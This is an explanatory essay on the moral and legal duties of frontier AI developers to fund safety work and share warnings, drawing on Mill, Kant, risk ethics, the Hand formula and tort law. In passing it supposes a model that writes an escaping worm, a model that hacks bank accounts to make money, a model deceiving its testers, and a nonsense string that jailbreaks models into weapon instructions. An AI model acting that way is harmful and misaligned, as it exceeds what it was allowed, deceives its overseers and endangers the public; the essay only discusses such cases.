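# How much safety investment and information sharing AI developers owe to others

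## What separates an obligation from charity, and can a company have either?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies put money, staff and compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) into making their systems less likely to cause serious harm. They also share some of what they learn, including warnings that a particular danger exists and safety methods (know-how for finding or reducing danger). Ethicists have written at length about whether outsiders may demand such contributions, but most of this work concerns individuals, and much of it is about giving to the poor. Views on AI developers range from holding that they owe little beyond obeying the law and keeping their contracts to holding that whoever builds a dangerous technology must pay to make it safe.

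Suppose one developer pays a team to test, before each release, whether its new model would help a user break into a hospital's computers. A second developer gives a yearly sum to a university group that studies AI safety. The next year, both stop to save money. The university group loses income and the world loses some research, but most people would hesitate to say the second developer has wronged anyone, provided it had made no promise. The first case looks different, because if someone uses the untested model to shut down a hospital, the hospital has a complaint against that developer in particular.

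An obligation is something it is wrong for an agent not to do, so others may fairly demand it. Charity is help that is good to give but not wrong to withhold. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than is due.

### Duties with and without a claimant

In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill defines a duty as something others may exact from a person as they would exact a debt. On his account, to call conduct wrong is to say that the person deserves to be punished for it, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. Others may have good reasons not to demand that he do his duty, but he could not complain if they did. There are other acts that we hope people will do and admire them for doing. We may think less of someone who omits them, but we accept that he was not obliged to do them.

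Mill then divided duties into perfect and imperfect ones. A perfect duty gives some "assignable person" a right, as a loan gives the lender a right to repayment. An imperfect duty is also binding, but no particular person has a right to its performance. We must practise beneficence, for example, but not towards any given individual or at any set time. Philosophers now call a duty "directed" when one party owes it to a particular other and would wrong them by breaching it.

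Immanuel Kant had used the same terms with a different emphasis. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, quotes Kant's early definition of a perfect duty as one that allows no exception for the sake of inclination. This definition concerns how strict a duty is, and a duty can be strict even if no one has a right to its performance. Some philosophers hold, for example, that we have duties to future people even though people who do not yet exist have no rights against us.

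Perfect duties allow no exceptions for inclination, but imperfect duties apparently do. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on Kant, repeats a question from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who found this baffling: what sort of duty could it be, if we are free to do it or not as we please? Kant's reply, in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), is that these duties require us to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leave open how and how much we do towards it. We may not abandon the end itself. Kant wrote the merit of fulfilling such a duty as +a and the lack of merit in failing as 0, and reserved demerit, −a, for someone who makes it a principle not to comply. Because the duty applies across a series of choices, a developer can turn down one outside safety project without breaking it, but breaks it by resolving never to help anyone outside the company.

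Scholars disagree about how much freedom this leaves. On the rigorist reading, which Galvin finds in Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld, only another duty or impossibility excuses a failure to help. A donor may choose between two effective charities but must give the money. Galvin defends a looser reading, on which people may sometimes pass up a chance to do good in order to pursue their own interests. One of his reasons applies fairly well to companies too. A person could be helping someone at almost any moment, so the rigorist duty would bear on every decision. A company under such a duty could hardly justify spending a dollar on a better photo editor while any safety question remained open. But the looser duty also sets a minimum. In Galvin's example, a $5 cheque from Elon Musk to Oxfam would hardly count as acting beneficently.

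"How much?" is hardest to answer for imperfect duties, such as charity. If Galvin owes a colleague $5, he can pay in cash, by cheque or through a payment app, but he can't pay just $1, because the debt fixes the sum. An imperfect duty sets no exact amount. It does have a minimum, since doing nothing, or next to nothing, would violate it, but there is no formula for finding that minimum. Kant thought it impossible to set definite limits on how much of our own welfare we must give up for others.

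The modern debate about acts beyond duty began with J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Until then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002, revised 2024), moral theory had sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. Urmson's example was a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. His act is better than merely permitted, yet nobody could have blamed him for holding back. Thirty years later Urmson regretted the label his essay had made popular, because it lumped heroic sacrifice together with ordinary considerateness. His concern applies to AI developers too, since releasing a minor testing tool and giving up a year's lead over competitors might both count as "going beyond duty" but have little else in common.

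Some philosophers deny that there are any such acts. *'Saints and Heroes'* (1980), a reply that borrows Urmson's title, puts his examples back into the traditional three classes. Such denials rest on the idea that if an act is the best one available, the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, so leaving it undone cannot be blameless. The usual answer is that "ought" has two uses. You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition, and you ought to attend the faculty meeting, but only the meeting is an obligation, because of some connection between you and it. A good outcome is not enough to create that connection. It would be good if somebody funded the university group, but to show that a particular developer is obliged to do so, one has to give a reason that applies to that developer. Perhaps it created the danger, can best afford to reduce it, profits from it, or promised to help. Most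 of the argument over what AI developers owe is about whether any of these reasons holds.

### Five tests

The definitions yield five questions that one can put to anything a developer does for safety.

1. Who may complain if the developer stops? If a particular person or group could say "you owed this to me", the duty is directed. If anyone may criticise and nobody can claim, it is imperfect at most.
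2. Who chooses the amount? A debtor does not. Someone with an imperfect duty chooses within limits, and a giver of charity may choose zero.
3. Does omission deserve blame? A single omission is enough where the duty is perfect. Where it is imperfect, blame fits a settled policy of doing nothing or almost nothing.
4. Would the force of law be fitting? The question is not whether a statute exists. Mill thought compulsion rightful in principle for duties of every kind, though often unwise; Kant thought that only duties of justice admit outside legislation. On either view a missing law proves little. Forcing someone to perform an act of charity, by contrast, would be absurd however much good it did.
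5. Does the giver earn thanks? Repaying a loan earns none, whereas a gift calls for gratitude.

These criteria sometimes conflict. The fifth is the least reliable, since Kant allowed merit for fulfilling imperfect duties and people praise firefighters for doing their jobs. Public gratitude for a developer's safety paper therefore does not show that publishing it was charity. Blame is the better guide, because an obligation is something it would be wrong not to do.

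Testing before release is an obligation by every criterion. The hospital is entitled to complain if the developer skips it. The developer may choose its tools but may not do only half the testing, though how much is enough is a hard question. Even one reckless release deserves blame, legal safety rules would be fitting, and the developer earns no thanks for testing, just as a carmaker earns none for checking the brakes. The university gift counts as charity, at least when we consider only that gift to that group. This changes a little if the developer encouraged the group to hire staff in expectation of next year's money, since Mill considered it unjust to disappoint expectations that one has knowingly raised.

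A developer may have a duty to do something for safety beyond its own products, even if it can choose what to do. A company that had ample means but did nothing of the kind year after year might well deserve blame, and a government might reasonably tax all developers to pay for common research. A grant could then be one optional way to fulfill that duty. Companies and their critics can easily end up arguing about different questions. The company says, correctly, that nobody had a right to the grant, and the critics reply, perhaps also correctly, that it had to do something.

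### Whether a company can owe anything

Kant, Mill and Urmson wrote about people, but a company has no conscience, and a sceptic may think that "the company did wrong" just means "some of its managers did wrong".

Peter French argued otherwise in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He said a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart that fixes who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's and not just an employee's. When people act through that structure, their separate acts and motives combine into a decision made for the company's reasons, which may differ from the private reasons of everyone involved.

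Christian List and Philip Pettit made the idea more precise in *Group Agency* (2011), mainly through a puzzle about voting. For example, a three-member release committee might agree to delay a model if and only if the danger is serious and a delay would fix it.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would a delay fix it? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
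| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To act coherently over time, a committee needs a procedure for resolving such conflicts, such as voting on the premises and accepting the result. Under that procedure, it will delay the release even though two of its three members think a delay is wrong. The committee's judgement is then no longer a simple sum of its members' judgements, which is why List and Pettit treat such groups as agents in their own right. They argue that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about what is at stake, and has enough control to act on that judgement. A developer with a release committee and a written safety policy seems to meet all three conditions.

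Critics such as Manuel Velasquez reply that only human beings carry out a company's acts, and that blaming the company lets the guilty individuals avoid blame. This is a serious objection to blaming the company *instead of* its officers, but nothing in French or in List and Pettit requires that. If companies can have no duties, then directors and executives must answer for what they do with the company's resources, and almost the same question arises about what they owe.

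Whether a company can perform charity is less clear than whether it can have obligations. On some definitions, an act is supererogatory, or beyond duty, only if its intention is altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether governments can perform such acts, since impersonal institutions cannot feel benevolence or sacrifice themselves, and the same doubt applies to companies. Writers on business ethics tend to reject it. Mazutis, in *Supererogation* (2014), argues that the clearest cases of companies exceeding their duty lie beyond what people ordinarily mean by corporate social responsibility, while a study summarised by SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, treats such voluntary acts as central to it. If charity is simply help that is good to give and not wrong to withhold, companies can give it without feeling benevolent. The encyclopedia also questions whether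 governments can be generous with money that came from other people, and that doubt is harder to dismiss.

### Friedman's argument and the public benefit corporation

Milton Friedman argued against corporate giving in a 1970 *New York Times Magazine* essay. He said an executive is an employee of the company's owners, whose job is to make them as much money as possible within the limits of law and ethical custom. If the executive spends more on a social cause than law and ethical custom require, he is spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages fall. In Friedman's view, the executive is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him. Owners who care about the cause can still give their own money.

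On this view, managers wrong the shareholders by making the university gift unless it serves the business, say by helping the developer recruit. But law, custom or long-run profit may well call for testing. Friedman's theory is therefore about what managers owe and to whom, and it puts owners first. Its point about unelected executives is a serious one when a handful of companies decide which AI dangers get funding.

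The best reply to Friedman accepts much of his argument but holds that working for someone cannot give an employee a permission the employer never had. If it would be wrong for the shareholders themselves to expose a hospital to an untested model, it is wrong for a manager to do it for them. Friedman's argument therefore applies to charity but does not weaken obligations to outsiders. His own exception for ethical custom supports the same conclusion, although custom in a young industry may not yet address the danger.

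Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied on economic grounds in 2017 that Friedman's division of labour, in which the company earns money and its owners give it away, works only where the good deed can be separated from the business. A shareholder can give her dividend to a university, but she cannot use it to test an unreleased model, because only the company has access. If shareholders care about the harm such a model could do, a manager who ignores it serves them badly. The same reasoning covers research that others could use but that requires a frontier model, though not company gifts to a university, which shareholders could make themselves.

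Owners can also agree in advance to aims other than profit. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The company must report to its stockholders on its efforts at least every two years.

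This answers Friedman's complaint about consent, since anyone who buys the shares knows the terms. But it creates less of a debt to the public than the name suggests. The statute lets the directors choose how much to spend, and they owe no duty under it to members of the public on account of the benefit named in the charter. Only stockholders with a large enough holding, generally 2% of the shares, can sue over the balancing. Under the tests, the legal duty therefore resembles an imperfect one, and any stronger claim by outsiders has to rest on moral grounds that would also apply to an ordinary company.

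### What a developer might owe, and to whom

"Safety" covers at least four things that a developer might owe: research on its own models, research useful to everyone, warnings of danger, and the safety methods it has found. Outsiders often cannot do the research on a developer's own models. Others can benefit from general research without contributing, so each developer has a reason to leave it to somebody else. A warning usually takes little effort once the developer knows of the danger, and delay can make it worthless. A safety method may have taken years to find and may be worth money to a competitor. Someone might consistently hold that developers must test their own models and warn of dangers, but may fund general research as they see fit and keep their methods to themselves.

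The possible claimants also differ. Users have a contract with the developer and rely on what it tells them. Members of the public have no contract and may bear risks they didn't choose. They can still have a claim even if nobody can name the victims in advance, just as a driver with bad brakes has duties to strangers on the road. In ordinary commerce, rivals can expect little beyond fair competition.

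A developer can owe it to one party to give something to another. If a rival's model endangers the public, a developer might owe it *to the public* to warn the rival. The rival would then have no right of its own to the information and could not bargain the duty away. Reports to governments, including the incident reports that some laws now require, often work the same way, because the officials who read them act for the people the danger might reach.

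Future people are the hardest case for the first test, since they cannot complain now and may have no rights on which to base a complaint. This is not a problem for those who think duties can exist without rights. But a claim that developers owe something to "humanity", present or future, needs more support than the size of the benefit. Mill pointed out that if mankind at large has a right to all the good we can do, every act of generosity becomes an obligation, which leaves no room for charity.

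## Does creating a risk create a duty to pay for reducing it?

The contribution principle holds that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. People apply it without much thought to factories, dams and dangerous dogs. It is also the most direct reason for calling a frontier developer's safety investment an obligation, because it depends on what the developer does and not on how rich or generous it is. The argument has four steps:

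1. Everyone has a claim that others not expose them to serious risk without good reason.
2. Frontier developers expose people to serious risk by training, storing and releasing their models.
3. A developer has good reason to impose such a risk only if it has taken the precautions that the people exposed can fairly expect.
4. So a developer that goes ahead without those precautions wrongs the people it exposes. Paying for them is a condition of acting permissibly, and no gift.

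A developer has a duty to pay for reducing a model's risks only if it builds the model. In the same way, a haulier whose lorry has worn brakes can either mend them or stop driving the lorry, but the price of new brakes doesn't excuse driving with worn ones. A start-up that can't afford adequate precautions isn't excused from taking them either, so it has a reason not to train the model.

The second step is a disputed factual claim. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%. It adds that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and a reader may reasonably give them little weight. But the second step requires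 only that the risk be serious, so someone who thinks talk of extinction is fantasy could still accept it because of less extreme cases. In one hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts.

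### Which risks are acceptable?

Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the words "without good reason". A driver slightly raises the chance that someone in her town will die, so if people had a right against every risk, nobody could drive. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways that believers in such a right can avoid this problem. They can set a threshold, so that only a large enough risk violates the right, or they can say that people may sometimes infringe the right but must then compensate. The paper finds serious practical problems with both.

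Robert Nozick saw a problem with the idea that imposing a risk violates someone's rights only above a certain probability of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, he pointed out that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights on the traditional view. Because that view sets no minimum harm, it has no obvious place for a minimum probability.

Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities outright would be a very great loss, and expects compensation to play a large part in any compromise. Compensation works well enough for minor harms such as a dented car, but badly for an engineered pandemic, because the victims may be dead and the damages may exceed everything the developer owns. The worse the possible harm, the more the duty has to consist of precaution.

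The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He then has to say what overrides it. Any answer has to protect people and also leave them room to act, so Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, counts the rights of those who impose risks as well as the rights of those exposed to them.

One answer is to weight each possible loss and benefit by its probability, and allow the risk if the total expected benefits exceed the total expected losses. This at least explains why a lucky escape does not excuse recklessness. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone sends a heavy load across an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Most people would still call the decision wrong, and they would presumably say the same of a developer that released an untested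 model without mishap.

The method gives odd results in other cases. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die has an expected toll of 0.0005, so anyone who adds up lives must prefer the second risk. They can't give extra weight to avoiding the larger disaster, although many people want to do so for AI. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, objects that the method also treats endangering oneself for a gain the same as endangering someone else for that gain.

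George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) argues that people must put up with the risks they all impose on one another to roughly the same degree, but that someone injured by a greater and different kind of risk than he imposes in return is entitled to compensation. Two aircraft flying in the same area endanger each other equally, but a homeowner under the flight path poses no danger to the pilot. If the plane comes down on her house, the plane's owner must therefore compensate her, even if he took every care. Fletcher allowed excuses, such as when the person creating the risk could not have known of it.

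On this test, the public's claim against frontier developers looks strong. A nurse or a shopkeeper poses no risk to OpenAI comparable to the risk a dangerous model could pose to them, and developers that publish warnings about their own technology can hardly claim they were unaware of the danger. Rival developers are more like the two aircraft, so they have weaker claims against one another. But Fletcher was writing about who pays after an injury. His argument supports a duty to take precautions only if we add that it is wrong to impose an unequal risk carelessly, which few people would deny.

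Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no good moral basis for Fletcher's test. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. The first strongly supports making developers pay, since nobody else can test an unreleased model. The second is less clear, because millions of people who might suffer from AI also use it.

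The remaining answer is consent. If a risk were acceptable only when everyone exposed to it agreed, any resident could veto her neighbour's car, and a single objection would stop AI development. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. But they disagree about what people would choose. John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this approach helps at all with risks in existing societies, where people know their own place.

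Hansson's own suggestion combines exchange with something close to consent. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Neighbours may drive past each other's houses, for example, because each gets the same permission in return. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits. A developer could meet this condition if its models help the people they endanger and it keeps the danger low. The condition would be harder to meet for a farmer who never uses AI but could die in a pandemic that a model helped someone start.

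A frontier developer owes some precaution under all of these answers. They differ on how much, and only the expected-cost answer includes a formula.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted their mooring lines but didn't secure them well enough. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank and lost its cargo of flour.

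In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had also been careless, which would prevent it from recovering its full loss from the others at fault. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability multiplied by the injury (B < PL). Hand held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

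Applied to safety research, P has to be the *reduction* in probability that the research brings about. Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on research that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss from 1% to 0.9%, a fall of 0.1 percentage point. The research avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is five times its cost. Under the formula the developer must do it. (Using the full 1% would give $100 billion and would seem to justify paying fifty times as much as now for the same small improvement.)

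Nobody knows such a probability to one decimal place. If the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the possibilities are:

| Fall in the chance of a $10 trillion loss | Expected loss avoided | Does it exceed the $2 billion cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage point | $1 billion | No |
| 0.1 percentage point | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | $100 billion | Yes |

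The break-even point is 0.02 percentage point. The developer may not know whether the research would reach it, but uncertainty of this kind usually favours doing the research. Someone who thinks the three rows equally likely should expect the research to avoid $37 billion on average. Someone who gives the bottom figure, 0.01, a 98% chance and the top one a 2% chance should still expect it to avoid about $3 billion.

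A sceptic has reason to doubt the second calculation, because a 2% guess about the top row supplies two-thirds of the total, and anyone can produce a large number by imagining a large enough disaster. The result also depends as much on the size of the loss as on the probability. Ben Friedman mentions estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If the research still lowered the probability by 0.1 percentage point, it would be worth $125 million against a disaster like Katrina, far less than it costs, and $16 billion against one like the pandemic. A developer that rejects the research, or a critic who demands it, therefore needs to say which number they dispute and why.

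According to *Justice and Reasonable Care in Negligence Law*, legal academics invented this test of weighing total risk against total utility, and courts almost never use it to decide whether somebody was negligent. Courts instead apply various criteria that depend on the rights and relationships of the parties. Hand himself offered the algebra only as a possible way to bring the idea "into relief".

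Some American safety statutes require more than Hand's formula. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating distinguishes three standards. Cost-justified precaution, the standard in Hand's formula, requires precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. Feasible precaution, which Keating finds in the Clean Air Act, requires reducing a significant risk until further reduction would threaten the long-run health of the activity. The safe-level standard, which governs pesticide residue on food, permits no significant risk, whatever the cost. Under the feasibility standard, a developer in the table's first row might have to pay $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, as long as a significant risk remained and the industry could bear the expense.

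Keating defends such standards by arguing that serious physical harm damages a person's ability to pursue any aim, while few benefits improve that ability as much. If he is right, the Hand formula sets a minimum. Those who think only welfare matters will reply that the extra billion would save more lives elsewhere, and they may well be right about a single decision. Keating answers that the victims and the beneficiaries are different people, so we cannot treat the choice as one person's trade-off between her own gains and losses.

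### What the law asks of a developer

Tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation, already imposes a version of the contribution principle. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone in the United States owes a general duty of reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a hospital can sue a developer it has never dealt with. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Failure to follow industry safety standards is strong evidence against the developer.

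Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took all due care. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Training frontier models might qualify, since few companies do it and the risks could be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category, and they generally refuse to apply the rule to makers of dangerous objects once the makers no longer control them.

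The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes a model bill for American states that would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

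Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a qualified defence of negligence instead. He thinks negligence takes better account of the benefits of a model that go to people other than its developer. To make carelessness easier to prove, he would let a case reach the jury without further evidence of it when a model does something closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect.

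Misuse is a harder case because a criminal who uses a model to write a worm is the obvious person to blame, and the developer may say that any risk it created became harm only through his actions. Courts tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developers' own public warnings make it easier to show that it was, though some courts have protected gun makers even from liability for misuse they could foresee. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to shield developers from tort liability for customer misuse if they opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers would still have some duty to take precautions, because they would have to earn the certificate, but the certifier would enforce that duty instead of the courts.

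In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, American legislators proposed making AI developers more accountable for harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators from both parties pressed at the end of September for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The moral argument does not depend on whether any of these proposals passes.

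Liability can also have a bad effect on the very research at issue. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. One can see why: a company that has studied a danger will find it harder to tell a jury that the danger was unforeseeable. On the contribution principle this is no excuse, since someone who exposes others to a possible danger ought to find out how bad it is. But it gives some support to his conclusion that society urgently needs regulation before the harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look. (When the law obliges someone to warn others of what he finds is a separate matter.)

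### Damage too large to pay for

Suppose the developer in the worked example is worth $1 trillion. If the $10 trillion disaster happens, its victims can collect at most $1 trillion. Cutting the chance by 0.1 percentage point therefore saves the company an expected $1 billion, half of what the research costs. If the company cares only about its own losses, it will skip the research, even though the research is worth $10 billion to the world. Strict liability does not help, because a company required to pay for all the harm it causes still can't pay more than it has.

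Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance alone would not fix this, because a company that expects to pay nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause unless they are liable for them.

Ben Friedman, then a law student, proposed that if a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other frontier firms should have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying more. A formula might estimate each firm's riskiness from its compute, model size and AI revenue. He based the proposal on US state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

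Suppose there are five other developers, each also worth $1 trillion. The victims could then collect up to $6 trillion. The research would save the other five an expected $5 billion in total, so they would have good reason to press the first developer to do it, or even to help pay. Friedman hopes that firms would monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer. The scheme raises the cap on what victims can collect, but they would still bear $4 trillion of the loss.

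Firms might take more risks if others would pay the damages. To counter this, Friedman mainly proposes that the responsible firm exhaust its own resources before anyone else pays, though he thinks a lower threshold may be better where the firm's collapse would itself make the world less safe. He also concedes that the scheme depends on the underlying law. If courts seldom find developers liable, there will rarely be unpaid damages to share.

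The contribution principle does not obviously support making a careful developer pay for a reckless rival's disaster, since the careful developer did not create that risk. Each company may be partly responsible for what its rivals do, because it adds to the pressure that makes them hurry, but that hardly justifies ruining five companies for the fault of one. Friedman's own argument, which is about incentives, is a better defence: somebody has to bear the excess, and other developers can do more to prevent the disaster than the victims can.

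### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots for years, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Friedman quotes this as an example of how competition works. Developers can also argue in their defence that if a dangerous model will exist in any case, the developer who builds it makes nobody worse off, and so has not added to the risk and has nothing to pay for.

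But a developer's dangerous model rarely takes the place of the one a rival would have built anyway. The world then has two dangerous models, each a separate chance for something to go wrong, and the newcomer may also make the rival hurry. Even where one model would replace the other, accepting this defence could leave nobody responsible. Six developers could each say truthfully that the other five would have gone ahead, even though all six chose to create the danger. We don't excuse a man for selling stolen goods on the grounds that the next stall would have sold them.

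The defence that someone else would build the model anyway has some force for anyone who judges acts purely by their results. If a careful developer takes the place of a reckless one, and the chance of disaster falls from 1% to 0.5%, the careful developer has made people safer even though it built something dangerous. This could be a good reason to build it, but only if the developer is in fact more careful than the company it displaces. A developer that relies on this defence would lose it by cutting its investment in safety.

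### Benefits that outweigh the risks

Developers also point to medical discoveries, cheaper services and economic growth. If AI does far more good than harm, the public has no complaint on balance and perhaps should be grateful.

Even if the benefits are that large, they do not by themselves justify leaving out a precaution, just as saving many lives does not excuse a surgeon from washing her hands. The right comparison is between building the model with the precaution and building it without. In the example, the $2 billion of research would remove $10 billion of expected loss without giving up any of the medical discoveries.

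The objection is stronger when precaution causes delay. Suppose the research delays a model by a month, and the public permanently loses $12 billion of benefits as a result. The true burden is then $14 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion saved. A developer may fairly count such losses, though it should be wary of its own estimates because it profits from early release. Keating's priority for avoiding harm does not automatically defeat the objection, since a model that helps cure a disease also prevents death and disability, the same kinds of harm that precaution is meant to prevent.

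The benefits of a risk may still go to one person and the harm to another. Fletcher discusses a Minnesota case of 1910, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. The court found this reasonable because putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but the ship's owner still had to pay the dock's owner $500 for the damage. Similarly, large benefits may permit a developer to run a risk without excusing it from compensating whoever gets hurt.

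### Whose risks does the principle cover?

The contribution principle applies only to risks that the developer itself helps create. It covers testing and safeguards for the models a developer trains, security for the copies it stores, and research into how those models might go wrong. By itself, it does not require the developer to make a rival's model safer or fund a university's work on problems its own models do not raise. Someone who thinks developers owe little could accept the argument so far and still say that they need not support safety work in the wider field.

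But the two kinds of work overlap. A method for detecting when one company's model is deceiving its testers may well work on other companies' models, so a developer that does the research it owes will often produce something of general use. That does not mean it must give the method away. A developer can also contribute to dangers outside its own products. If it publishes a technique that makes models more capable, or lets others download and modify a model, it has some part in what others build. The Future of Life Institute's bill accounts for this by holding all the developers in a model's chain of development liable, and letting one that pays recover from the rest according to how much each contributed.

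These links extend the duty only as far as someone can trace them. A developer that has taken proper care with its own models, and did not contribute to another developer's dangerous model, has no further duty based on creating risk. Any duty to help beyond that would need a different justification.

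## Must a developer help with dangers it did not create?

Suppose a developer discovers, while testing its own model, that a short string of nonsense makes the model explain how to build a weapon. The developer repairs the flaw. Then one of its engineers finds that the same string works on a rival's model. The developer didn't build the rival's model and has taken proper care with its own, so the contribution principle gives it no duty to act. But most people would think it wrong to say nothing when one message to the rival might prevent many deaths.

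Their judgement seems to rest on a different idea, which is that those who can easily prevent great harm must do so, even if they had no part in causing it. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly in writing about famine and disease.

### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote at a time when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. With one unstated step written out, his argument runs:

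1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things of much less importance, such as fashionable clothes.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

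Step 2 is the strong form of Singer's principle. The moderate form requires us to prevent only what is *very* bad, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer illustrates this weaker form by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy.

The two forms differ in how much sacrifice they can require. Under the strong form, people must keep giving until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. If a developer could prevent a serious accident at a rival by delaying its own product for a year, the strong form would require the delay unless the delay did comparable harm. Under the moderate form, the developer could refuse if the delay meant, say, laying off half its staff. Both forms require the developer to tell the rival about the string of nonsense.

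Singer thinks the strong form is correct. In a postscript, he concedes to the philosopher John Arthur that people can disagree about what is morally significant without being obviously irrational. He calls the moderate form too weak because it makes the duty too easy to avoid. For example, a company could avoid it by deciding that its market share is morally significant.

Singer considers giving to famine relief an obligation, not an act of charity or generosity. But he says in a note that by "obligation" he means only what a person ought to do, and he treats what we should require of others as a separate matter. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still doubt that outsiders may demand the contribution.

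### Scanlon's two principles

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the objections of those who would bear its burdens with those of the people who would suffer without it. For example, a drowning person's objection to being left to drown is much stronger than a bystander's objection to getting wet to save them.

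This comparison supports what Scanlon calls the Rescue Principle, which holds that if you can prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. He also counts what a person has already given up in earlier rescues, so the principle does not demand unlimited sacrifice.

Scanlon's Principle of Helpfulness covers cases where nobody is in desperate need. In his example, you have information that would save another person a great deal of time and effort in pursuing her life's project. He holds that it would be wrong to keep it from her out of indifference, without a compelling reason. Telling her involves no significant sacrifice, so it would be unreasonable to reject a principle that required it.

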